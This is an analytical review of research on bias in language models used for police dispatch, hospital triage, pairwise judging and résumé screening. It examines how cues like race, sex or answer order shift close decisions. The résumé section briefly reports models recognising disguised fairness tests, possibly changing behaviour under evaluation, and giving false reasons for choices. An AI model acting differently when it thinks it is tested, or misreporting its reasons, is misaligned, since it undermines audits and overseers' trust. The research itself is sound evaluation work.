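The experiment may also have lost some of its closest cases. A program sorted the written replies into "yes" or "no" and discarded the 7% it couldn't classify, including replies that began "This depends on". It discarded 22% of the replies from Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% of those from Qwen3 30B. Temkit calculated that the overall effect, d = −0.17, could be from −0.025 to −0.32 under the most extreme assumptions about the missing answers.

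Human labels of ambiguity are a poor substitute for the model's own uncertainty. Temkit marked a third of the items as ambiguous, but the model's baseline answers were unanimous in 79% of the observations on those items. The labels also varied between people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, five outside annotators scored 0.53 overall and only 0.28 on code.

The averages suggest that the labels may still contain information that ten answers miss, although Temkit says they add little once the model's own uncertainty is known. The items labelled ambiguous had an average score of about −0.11. Most of them had unanimous baselines, so the unanimous ones must also have averaged about −0.11, compared with about −0.01 for the other unanimous items. A model may reject both a rude comment and a death threat ten times out of ten, while a person can see that the rude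 comment is much closer to acceptable.

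## Emergency calls that mention a suspect's religion, sex or race

A person's sense of which cases are doubtful also seems to predict where models go wrong in police dispatch. An operator must decide from a stranger's account how urgently to send officers. Gillooly (2019), who took 911 calls in the United States, describes one from a driver who had passed a tall, thin Black man on a street corner. The driver thought a gun was sticking out of the man's waistband but hadn't had a good look. Gillooly was torn between classifying the call as "man with gun", which brings several police units with lights and sirens, and "suspicious person".

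Some American call centres already use AI to sort non-emergency calls. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 language models would handle more serious calls. They wrote 15 matched pairs of call transcripts, in English and Mandarin. In five pairs, one transcript included a sign that someone was Muslim, such as Islamic dress or a name, and the other didn't. In another five, one caller described the suspect as a Black man and the other didn't describe him. The last five swapped a woman for a man. Each model judged each transcript 30 times, with varying small talk at the start and end of the call, for a total of 19,800 classifications.

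The models chose among five priority levels, adapted from a system that American dispatchers use. OMEGA (1) is for calls that need no officer, and ALPHA (2) is for routine follow-up. BRAVO (3) covers past crimes and possible dangers that nobody witnessed. DELTA (4) covers crimes in progress and violent or potentially violent people, and ECHO (5) is for dangers that require specialists.

In the six calls that describe violence in progress, the cue changed the average priority by 0.015 levels, ignoring direction. In the other nine, the change was 0.207 levels, about 14 times as much. Of the 330 comparisons, one for each combination of model, call and language, 34 showed a change of half a level or more, all in those nine calls. Guey and colleagues conclude that bias appears where a human dispatcher would have to use discretion.

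### A punch and an abandoned bag

Two of the calls come from stations and use the same kind of cue. In one, the caller sees a man punch another passenger on the platform. This is a violent crime in progress, which matches the definition of DELTA almost word for word. The models chose DELTA whether or not the caller's description suggested that the man was Muslim.

In the other call, a man leaves a backpack in a subway station and walks away quickly. The bag might hold a bomb or gym clothes. The call could be rated BRAVO, for a possible danger, or DELTA, for a potentially violent person. When the transcript suggested that the man was Muslim, the average priority rose by 0.385 levels in English and 0.227 in Mandarin. Nine of the 11 models raised the priority in English, and eight did in Mandarin. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 raised it by almost a full level in English.

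If the cue pushes every judgment by the same amount, that would explain both results, provided the bag call is near the boundary between two levels and the punch call is far from any boundary. But the audit supports this explanation less than the gap between 0.015 and 0.207 suggests.

### Two groups of calls, described afterwards

Guey and colleagues wanted to test whether bias varies with the severity of the incident, but they appear to have settled on these two groups after seeing the results. In their methods, they sort the calls only by religion, sex and race. In their results, they first separate six calls where the judgments barely changed from nine where they did, and then observe that the six are the violent ones. A significance test between groups formed this way will nearly always find a difference. The test also treats the 330 comparisons as independent, although they come from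 only 15 pairs of calls.

Still, the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If violence were unrelated to movement, there would be a 1 in 5,005 chance that the six violent calls would be the six with the least movement. Guey and colleagues also cite a study of 515,155 real police calls, in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of in-progress calls and 83% of the others.

It is less clear that the nine other calls are all ambiguous. One is about a woman asking shoppers for directions, which Guey and colleagues elsewhere give as an example of OMEGA, and another is about a bicycle stolen overnight. Describing the bicycle thief as Black did not significantly change the average priority in either language. The audit also recorded how each model's 30 answers to each call without the cue were spread over the five levels. Sorting the calls by that spread would test the effect of closeness more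 directly than sorting them by how ambiguous they seem to a reader.

Chance may explain some of the changes in the nine calls. Guey and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero and attribute any variation in the answers to the small talk, which had ten versions, each used three times. If a model always gave the same answer to the same text, every change would be a multiple of a tenth of a level. Several aren't, including 0.967 and −1.533, so some answers probably varied even when the text was the same. Measuring bias by absolute differences counts that variation as bias. The result for the abandoned bag is more reliable, because chance is unlikely to move nine of the 11 models in the same direction.

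### What a single level can hide

DELTA is a broad category. It accounts for 46% of real calls in the dispatch system, while ECHO accounts for fewer than one in 10,000. The six violent calls range from a punch to a stabbing with several victims, and the models assigned them all to DELTA. They even assigned DELTA to an office hostage-taking that Guey and colleagues describe as an ECHO call. Since the models give the same answer for a punch and a mass stabbing, we can't expect a small influence, such as a mention of someone's clothes, to change it.

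Suppose a model gives the abandoned bag a 40% chance of being DELTA or higher, with most of the rest on BRAVO, and gives the punch a 99.9% chance. A cue that adds 1.2 to the log-odds in both calls raises the bag to 69% and the punch to 99.97%. Because the model always gives its most likely answer, its rating of the bag rises by a full level while its rating of the punch stays the same, as it would if the cue had no influence on the punch.

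The probabilities would tell these possibilities apart. For each call, a researcher could calculate

L = ln[P(DELTA or ECHO) / P(OMEGA, ALPHA or BRAVO)]

with and without the cue, and subtract to get the push. It should be the same for both calls if the push is constant, and close to zero for the punch if the cue is only a tie-breaker. Where a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, a rating of urgency from 0 to 100 would be a rougher substitute, provided the violent calls don't all score 100.

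The same measurement would help compare models and languages. DeepSeek V3.2's priority ratings moved by 0.269 levels on average and Llama 4 Maverick's by only 0.033, but the cues may push Llama less, or its judgments may be farther from the line between two levels. Changing a person's sex moved the priority by 0.154 levels in Mandarin and 0.079 in English. That could mean that the bias is stronger in Mandarin, or that the translated calls happened to fall closer to a line.

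### The same cue in opposite directions

Even if there is an effect we can't see in the violent calls, a single shift in the threshold can't explain the results for the other calls. The table gives the average change across the 11 models. A positive number means the first version in the middle column received higher priority.

| Call | Versions compared | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man abandons a bag in the subway | Muslim, not described | +0.385 | +0.227 |
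| Man with a backpack stands near a monument for 30 minutes | Muslim, not described | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Black, not described | +0.116 | +0.062 |
| Man follows the caller home | Black, not described | −0.220 | −0.110 |
| Stranger follows the caller home | Female caller, male caller | +0.267 | +0.368 |

(The two Mandarin figures for Black suspects could be due to chance.)

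A sign that the man was Muslim raised the priority of the call about the bag and lowered the priority of the call about the man at the monument. A lower threshold alone would have raised the priority of both calls or left it unchanged.

Averaging over 11 models could produce such a reversal even if no single model reversed, and the result for the monument does depend on just two of them. In Mandarin, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 2 levels and DeepSeek by 1.53, while the other nine models raised it by about 0.07 on average. But DeepSeek also gave the abandoned bag a higher priority when the man seemed to be Muslim, so the same cue can raise or lower the priority a single model assigns.

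The size of Claude's change is also hard to explain by a small effect. A small effect can lower a call by one level if the call is just above a threshold. A two-level drop crosses two thresholds, so either the effect was large or the level in between was very narrow.

More plausibly, the cue changed what the models took the call to be about. A man who leaves a bag in a station and hurries off resembles a bomber in a news story, and a mention of Islam may strengthen the resemblance. A man who stands near a monument has done nothing wrong. If the caller mentions his religious dress, the dress may seem to be the reason for the call, and a model that has learned to avoid religious profiling may discount the report. Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models' responses to Black suspects, though they can't tell from their data whether it did.

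This also makes it harder to say which answer is biased. A caller's prejudice is a fair reason to doubt that a man is dangerous, but not a good reason to take a woman less seriously when she says a man has followed her for several blocks, whatever his race.

Another weakness of the comparison is that, for religion and race, the second transcript doesn't describe the suspect, so some of the change may come from adding any description. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that, in hospital triage, some added details changed the severity score whether they were worded positively or negatively. A third transcript that mentioned a white man, or a man in a baseball cap, would have shown how much of the change depends on the group.

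The pairs that swap a woman for a man avoid this problem, and their results are more consistent. The models gave female victims higher priority than male ones, and none favored men when a stranger followed the caller home. That could be a constant bias, though a dispatcher might also have a legitimate reason to think a woman in that position is in more danger.

### Questions with no answer in the text

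A dispatcher has to act on a doubtful call, but in some tests the model can decline to answer. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, introduced by Parrish and colleagues in 2022. It has 58,492 items, each with a short passage, a question about the people in it, and three possible answers, one of which is a version of "unknown". In the ambiguous items, the passage doesn't contain the answer. For example, the passage might describe an old man and a young man trying to order a taxi by phone, and the question might be who was struggling with the app.

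Early results fit the idea that models rely on stereotypes when information is missing. Question-answering models of the time often chose the person who fitted the stereotype when the passage gave no answer. The bias was smaller when the passage did give an answer, but the models were still up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if that answer agreed with the stereotype.

However, these items resemble the insurance clerk's empty file more than the abandoned bag. "Unknown" is plainly correct, so a model that understands the task can choose it by a wide margin. A low bias score on BBQ may therefore show only that a model has learned when to answer "unknown".

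Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested four general language models and eight "decision models", which return a choice with probabilities instead of writing text. Of 143 bias scores, one for each combination of model setup and type of stereotype, 97 differed significantly from zero, and 94 of those leaned towards the stereotype. But Jev, a commercial decision model, answered "unknown" to 99.5% of the ambiguous items.

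The usual BBQ score for ambiguous items multiplies how far a model's answers lean toward the stereotype by its error rate. With an error rate of 0.5%, Jev can't score more than 0.5 on a scale that runs to 100, even if every wrong answer follows the stereotype. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities still leaned toward the stereotype.

Suppose a model gives "unknown" a probability of 99%, the stereotyped answer 0.8% and the other answer 0.2%. It will always answer correctly, but it favours the stereotype by four to one. In another audit that Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe, removing the option to abstain turned abstentions into confident stereotyped choices. (Forcing a choice also changes the task, so this doesn't mean that the model would have acted on the stereotype otherwise.)

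Probabilities can reveal such a lean only if they are precise enough. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, so the 99.9% and 99.97% chances for the punch in the earlier example would both appear as 1.00, and the push would again be hidden.

### Severity in hospital triage

Hospitals sort patients by urgency, much as dispatchers sort calls. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). If bias disappears when the danger is obvious, it should be weakest at level 1.

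*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) is one of the audits that year. It reports its results by severity and doesn't show that irrelevant cues matter mostly in close decisions. Young and Matthews gave five models 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions based on real hospital records. The descriptions in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name. The triage level changed in between 9.9% and 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

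In Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the changes were most one-sided for patients whom nurses had placed at level 1. The female version received the less urgent level in 75 pairs and the male version in 37, a ratio of 2.03 to 1, compared with 1.34 to 1 across all patients. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the female version received the less urgent level more often than the male version at every level of severity.

Changes were rarer among the most urgent patients, so the ratio alone is misleading. Gemini changed its answer in roughly 7% of the 1,570 or so pairs at level 1, compared with 13% of the rest. Changes against women outnumbered changes against men by 2.4% of pairs at level 1 and 1.6% elsewhere, a difference small enough to be chance. So there is no sign that the bias against women was weaker among the most urgent patients.

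This is consistent with the idea that closeness matters, because an urgent case can still be a close one. Nurses had put 16.8% of the patients at level 1, but Gemini put only 1.6% there. It placed 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients at level 2. A gravely ill patient can therefore be near the model's boundary between levels, which differs from the nurses' boundary. The violent police calls were also severe but, judging by the answers, fell well inside one level.

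The direction of the effect also depended on the patient. Among people aged 65 and over, Gemini's changes went against women 2.13 times as often as against men, but among those aged 18 to 44 they went slightly more often against men. For chest pain, Gemini's changes went against women 4.83 times as often as against men, and DeepSeek's went against women in 91 pairs and against men in 10. A constant bias for or against women wouldn't vary like this, though a patient's sex and age can be medically relevant to chest pain.

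Other audits offer only indirect evidence on severity. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added single facts about race, language, insurance or housing to the records of 352 children, and told the models to ignore such facts. They break down the results by fact and direction, but not by severity. They also repeated the test on textbook-style cases, which are probably clearer than real records. Eight of nine models changed their answers less often on the textbook cases when a demographic fact was added. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b kept its answer 47% of the time on the real records and 74% on the textbook cases.

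One model, Google's medical model MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, didn't fit this pattern. Its answers changed by more than one level in 55% of the real cases and 54% of the textbook ones. Changes that large and frequent can't all come from patients near the boundary between two levels.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on patients' messages rewritten to change the patient's sex or the tone. The researchers kept only the cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation before and after the rewriting. In those cases, the rewriting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, but the researchers had selected the cases for that. A case that is easy for doctors can still be close for a model, so these losses don't show that the rewriting swayed the models on decisions that weren't close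 for them.

Pain is a harder test for the idea that ambiguity brings out bias, because no instrument measures it and doctors have long undertreated it in Black patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) varied race and sex in descriptions of patients in pain and tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

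They asked for both a pain rating from 0 to 10 and a decision about opioids, and the ratings gave much more conclusive results. On 50 cases written by clinicians, they could rule out a rating difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. For opioid decisions in their first study, which used four models and six cases, they couldn't rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points.

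## The order of two answers shown to a model judge

In pairwise judging, a model reads a question and two answers to it, usually written by other models, and picks the better one. Developers use large numbers of these verdicts to rank chatbots. Researchers could leave a patient's race out of the record in the triage audits, but they can't remove the order of the answers, because one has to come first.

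To find out whether order matters, researchers ask for each verdict twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. The verdict is consistent if the same answer wins both times. If the judge picks the first position both times, or the second both times, it has chosen a different answer each time, and at least one verdict is wrong.

Let g be the lead of answer A over answer B, in log-odds, for a judge with no preference for either position. Let b be the push towards whichever answer comes first. Then

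lead of A when it comes first = g + b

lead of A when it comes second = g − b

Half the sum of these leads is g, and half their difference is b, so the margin and the push can both be calculated from the probabilities a judge reports. If b is 1 and A is ahead by 0.6, A's probability of winning is 83% when shown first and 40% when shown second, so the verdict reverses. If A is ahead by 3 with the same b, the probabilities are 98% and 88%, and A wins either way. If the push is constant, a judge that always picks the more probable winner reverses its verdict only when neither answer leads by more than b.

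### A gap computed from the judge's own verdicts

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 15 judges and collected more than 150,000 verdicts. The judges compared answers from about 40 models with those of one older chatbot on general questions (MT-Bench) and those of a human on software tasks (DevBench). On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 82% of pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku did so on 57%.

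Shi and colleagues also asked each judge some questions three times, with the answers in the same order. GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time, and they conclude that chance doesn't explain position bias. When the three verdicts disagree, they usually split two to one, so a 97% rate means two runs of the same question would differ about 6% of the time. Chance could therefore account for about a third of GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts, though it probably doesn't explain most of the position bias.

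Judges were least consistent on answers from models that won about half their comparisons, and more consistent on answers from models that nearly always won or lost. Every judge showed this pattern, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that order matters most when two answers are similar in quality.

However, they calculated the quality gap from the judge's own verdicts. They gave each model a win rate, counting ties and inconsistent verdicts as half a win, and defined the gap as the distance between that rate and 50%. Write W and L for the shares of pairs that a model consistently wins and consistently loses. The half-wins cancel out, which leaves

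gap = |W − L| / 2

Consistency is W + L plus the share of consistent ties, so it is at least twice the gap. If the gap is 0.4, any judge's consistency must be at least 80%.

Suppose a judge reverses 10% of its verdicts on coding and 50% on essays, for reasons unrelated to quality, and a strong model wins all the consistent verdicts in both subjects. The model's gap is then 0.45 in coding and 0.25 in essays. Coding has both the larger gap and the more consistent verdicts, even though closeness caused none of the reversals.

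Consistency doesn't mathematically have to be low when the gap is small, so part of the relation may be real. But the gap can be small even when the answers weren't close. A model that wins half its comparisons easily and loses the other half badly has a gap of zero.

### Gaps measured by people

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, measured how close two papers were by the difference between their peer-review scores, which doesn't depend on the judge. For 5,000 pairs of conference papers, a language model judged which paper was better in each of 20 respects, such as theoretical rigour, with the papers shown in both orders. Its judgments were more consistent across the two orders when the scores were farther apart. The relation was too regular to be chance, but it was weak. Each extra point of difference went with about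 one percentage point more consistency, and the difference in scores explained only 1.5% of the variation in consistency.

We can learn little about close pairs from this, because to limit position bias, Bao and colleagues used only pairs of papers whose scores differed by more than one standard deviation. A large difference in scores also doesn't guarantee a wide margin on any of the 20 questions. In a separate analysis, reviewers' comments on these qualities explained only 6% of the variation in the scores they gave.

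In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) kept the close pairs. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading, and 200 student essays that people had marked from 1 to 6. Six fairly small models compared pairs of these texts in both orders. The table shows how often each model chose the same text both times, for the quarter of pairs that people had rated closest together and the quarter they had rated farthest apart.

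| Judge | School texts, closest | School texts, farthest | Essays, closest | Essays, farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |

In both sets, every judge was more consistent on pairs whose answers were farther apart in quality. Because people had set the gaps, this pattern can't be an artefact of the judges' own verdicts. It is the best evidence here that order matters most in close comparisons, though counting reversals can't show whether the effect of order is constant or grows with uncertainty.

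The position a model favours can vary with the texts it is judging. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school texts and the second 97% of the time on the essays.

Reversals in close pairs also do less harm to a ranking than one would expect from their number, because swapping two texts of nearly equal quality barely changes it. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across both sets, how well judges ranked the texts correlated strongly with their consistency on the pairs farthest apart in quality (0.90), but only weakly with their consistency on the closest pairs (0.25).

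### Smaller effects in newer judges

Order has much less influence on recent language models than on older ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave judges 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They counted the verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, then subtracted the number that changed when they repeated the prompt unaltered. For five language models from 2026, the difference was at most 6 verdicts per 100. For two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it was 21 for one and 37 for the other.

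The subtraction matters because Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when the same comparison was repeated without a swap. But in *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that two strong models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed only 2–4% of their verdicts after a swap, even without any subtraction. Both models had their built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

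Norman and colleagues tested 17 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, which has questions with objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. When the two answers were swapped, the judges changed an average of 10% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. A judge that can't solve a problem may not see the large difference in quality between a right answer and a wrong one, so the same pair can evidently be close for one judge and clear for another. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the correct label on 68% of the JudgeBench pairs and changed 38% of its verdicts after a swap, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 96% and changed 2%.

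The improvement in newer judges therefore doesn't show that the push has shrunk. The push may be as strong as before but have larger leads to overcome, as with the assistants that resisted users' guesses.

Not all new judges have improved. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, and found a position bias in all of them. The difference was 8 verdicts per 100 for Jev and 24 for Tev1, the most biased. Two of the eight were built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five language models that had shown no clear position bias. The experiment can't show whether the extra training, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation brought the bias back.

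Across most of the irrelevant cues in the study, including order, the decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. A constant push of 1 would reverse every verdict below 60% that it opposed and none above 90%. The observed figures combine cues of different strengths, some of which favoured the original verdict, so they neither confirm nor rule out a constant push from order.

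### Summaries that are hard to tell apart

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) seems to contradict the good results for newer judges. The researchers had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. They kept each summary to about a tenth of the article's length, because judges tend to prefer longer ones. Four judges, one of which had also written some of the summaries, compared each article's summaries in pairs, in both orders, and had to choose a winner. Depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, 24% to 53% of the choices reversed when the order was swapped.

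The choice of judges explains part of the difference. All four date from 2024 or 2025, while Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026. Norman and colleagues also tested two of the four, which shows how the same judge behaves on different material.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Summaries, article first | Summaries, article last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 38% | 28% | 46% |
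| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 12% | 25% | 24% |

(MT-Bench allows for ties, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the forced choices on summaries.)

GPT-OSS-120B changed its verdict at least twice as often on the summaries as on either benchmark. The judge was the same, so the difference must have come from the material or the prompt. A likely reason is that the summaries were close in quality, since competent models had written them all to the same length from the same article. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) deliberately compares close answers, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and calls this a stress test because obvious differences would make judges look more consistent.

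In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. Moving the article raised GPT-4o-mini's reversals from 28% to 46%, although the summaries were no closer than before.

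Zarei and colleagues also found that the pairs whose verdicts reversed were barely more alike than the others. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the reversed pairs averaged 0.876 and the rest 0.868. The researchers suggest that nearly all the pairs were hard to tell apart, so the judges relied on position. A constant bias toward one position would produce the same result. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar quality, because two nearly identical summaries can differ in one crucial number.

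Human verdicts would help show which pairs were close, but Zarei and colleagues didn't collect any. Even a human swap test can be hard to interpret. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate students compared answers, but each order was shown to different students, so a reversal could reflect a difference of opinion rather than an effect of the order.

### What a "tie" option removes

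Banning ties doesn't by itself produce many reversals, since the 2026 judges in the October study couldn't declare a tie either. But it changes what a reversal rate means, because when two options are equal, as with identical résumés, a forced choice has to depend on something irrelevant.

A hypothetical judge compares ten pairs of answers, in which the better answer leads by 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and so on up to 4.75. The judge adds 1 to the score of whichever answer comes first, then declares a tie if neither answer leads by more than 1.5.

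| Lead of the better answer | Forced choice | With a tie option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Reverses | Tie in both orders |
| 0.75 | Reverses | Tie in one order |
| 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25 | Consistent winner | Tie in one order |
| 2.75 to 4.75 (five pairs) | Consistent winner | Consistent winner |

Two of the ten verdicts reverse under forced choice, and none reverse when the judge can declare a tie. If a researcher discards every pair with a tie, only the five clearest pairs remain and their verdicts are all consistent, even though the order pushes the judge as much as before. If the researcher instead counts every verdict that differs between the two orders, the rate doubles from 20% under forced choice to 40% with the tie option, because the tie option replaces one boundary with two and a verdict can change near either.

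When Zarei and colleagues offered the judges an "Equal" option, outright reversals fell in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, but the total share of changed verdicts rose in six. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but it declared a tie in only one of the two orders for another 26%.

The option to declare a tie can also affect a judge that almost never uses it. DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie on one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first, yet the share of its verdicts that changed rose from 53% to 70%. Discarding close pairs can't explain this rise, so the new wording must have altered the judge's choices.

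The judges were most consistent when they could declare a tie and first had to analyse the summaries on each criterion, such as coherence or informativeness. Together, these two measures cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order by 44–65%, compared with judging each criterion without them. But much of this consistency came from ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders in 51–67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9–29%.

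## Names on résumés read by language models

When a model judge compares two résumés that differ only in the candidate's name, a tie is clearly the right answer, whereas it may be hard to say whether two summaries deserve a tie. Employers already use AI to screen applications, and some may have to defend doing so in court. In June 2026, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

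The experiments on human recruiters left it unclear whether a name matters most for a middling candidate. Language models should be easier to test, because a researcher can show them the same résumé under dozens of names.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of résumés in which they knew which candidate was better qualified. They collected 186 job advertisements, mostly in technology, and had language models list the required and preferred qualifications for each. A model then wrote a base résumé that met all the requirements and none of the preferences. They removed one, two or three required qualifications to create a weaker candidate, and added one, two or three preferred ones to create a stronger candidate.

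For pairs of equal merit, the researchers reworded the base résumé and gave the two versions different demographic signals. Some versions had only a name typical of Black or white men or women. Others had an explicit signal, such as an award from a professional association for one group.

Nine models compared the pairs and could decline to choose. Castleman and colleagues used two measures of validity. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which a model picks the better candidate, and discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose. The table shows criterion validity, averaged over résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

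| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 82% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 72% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 76% | 77% |
| Average of all nine | 73% | 88% | 93% |

In eight of the nine models, at least 84% of the errors were abstentions. Only Llama-3.1-8B picked the worse candidate more often than it abstained. Frequent abstention can make a model look fair. Llama-3.3-70B abstained on 96% of the equal pairs for software engineers, but it also failed to pick the better candidate in more than half of the pairs that were one qualification apart.

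Some of the responses counted as errors may have been correct. In one pair, the supposedly better candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. The advertisement asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a model could reasonably have decided that both candidates qualified.

Castleman and colleagues count a candidate as overrated when a model prefers that candidate to an equal one or fails to prefer a better rival. In unequal pairs, the models overrated all groups at similar rates, from 0.39 for white men to 0.46 for Black women. In equal pairs with explicit signals, they overrated white men at a rate of 0.14 and the other three groups at 0.24 on average. This looks like a bias against white men that appears only when the candidates are equally qualified.

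However, the unequal pairs signalled race and sex only through names. In equal pairs with names alone, the rates ranged from 0.10 for white men to 0.12 for Black women. That is a spread of two percentage points, compared with seven in the unequal pairs, so there is no sign that names mattered more between equals. The large gap appeared only with explicit signals, and an award is also an achievement, which a model may value differently depending on who gives it. (The rates for unequal pairs are also hard to reconcile with the table, which implies an average error rate of about 15%.)

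The option to abstain could explain why names made so little difference between equal candidates. A name's slight influence won't make a model choose between equals when it can call a tie. As with the judges of summaries, the close decisions are then the ones where one candidate is a little better, and there a name can change the result.

When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they picked white men least often overall, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The results also varied by job. When allowed to abstain, GPT-4o-mini chose Black nurse practitioners over equally qualified white ones by 42% to 21%, but its choices were nearly even for wind turbine technicians, at 39% to 43%.

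### Identical applications

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made the candidates even more alike by changing only the name. They took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and showed each profile under 40 names chosen to signal race and sex. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four, with ties allowed.

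The study used 40,726 requests and had 36 planned contrasts, one for each combination of three fields, four groups and three answer formats. None of the contrasts was significant after correction for the number of tests.

The researchers used four kinds of ranking bundles. In a separate session, they showed the models some of their own earlier requests and asked what each request was for. The models either chose from a list of purposes or answered in their own words.

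| Bundle | Tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, names of four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied every bundle of identical applications, although a name that sways a judge by a constant amount should matter most when the candidates are exactly equal. These ties can't be used to estimate the name's effect. A model can recognize that four applications have the same text without weighing the qualifications, and the instructions allowed equal ranks. It would therefore tie them whether it had no preference or one too weak to break the tie.

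The models may also have tied the candidates because they recognised a fairness test and were being careful. The hobby bundles were meant to check this, since a hobby isn't a protected attribute. But the models called those bundles fairness tests just as often, so recognition and identical text always occurred together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Having the models choose from a list of purposes also exaggerated how often they recognized a disguised fairness test. They chose "fairness test" for 74% of the bundles whose names all came from one group, even though those bundles couldn't have revealed any racial bias. When the models described the purpose in their own words, they called only 5% of those bundles fairness tests.

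Castleman and colleagues reworded the résumés in their equal pairs, which made them harder to recognise as copies. Some models chose between those candidates and sometimes gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. The models in that study were also older, so the rewording may not be the only reason for the difference.

### The smallest bias the study could find

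Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on the disguised bundles, which mixed applications of different quality. To check whether this method could detect a bias, they planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and tried to recover them. Sizes are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| Planted | Recovered |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
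| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The method reliably found disparities of 0.25 or more, but it couldn't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. In hiring, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.064 points in ratings, 0.47 percentage points in yes-or-no decisions, and 0.25 positions in rankings. Additional rankings later reduced the detectable difference in rankings to 0.074 positions and ruled out a difference of more than 0.052 positions between Black and white names. The rankings for lending and triage were less precise.

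Disguising the test makes small biases harder to detect, because they can't reverse the order of two applications that are far apart in quality. But some applications must have been fairly close, since the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average. That gain was about twice the largest effect of race or sex in the disguised rankings, although the difference could be due to chance.

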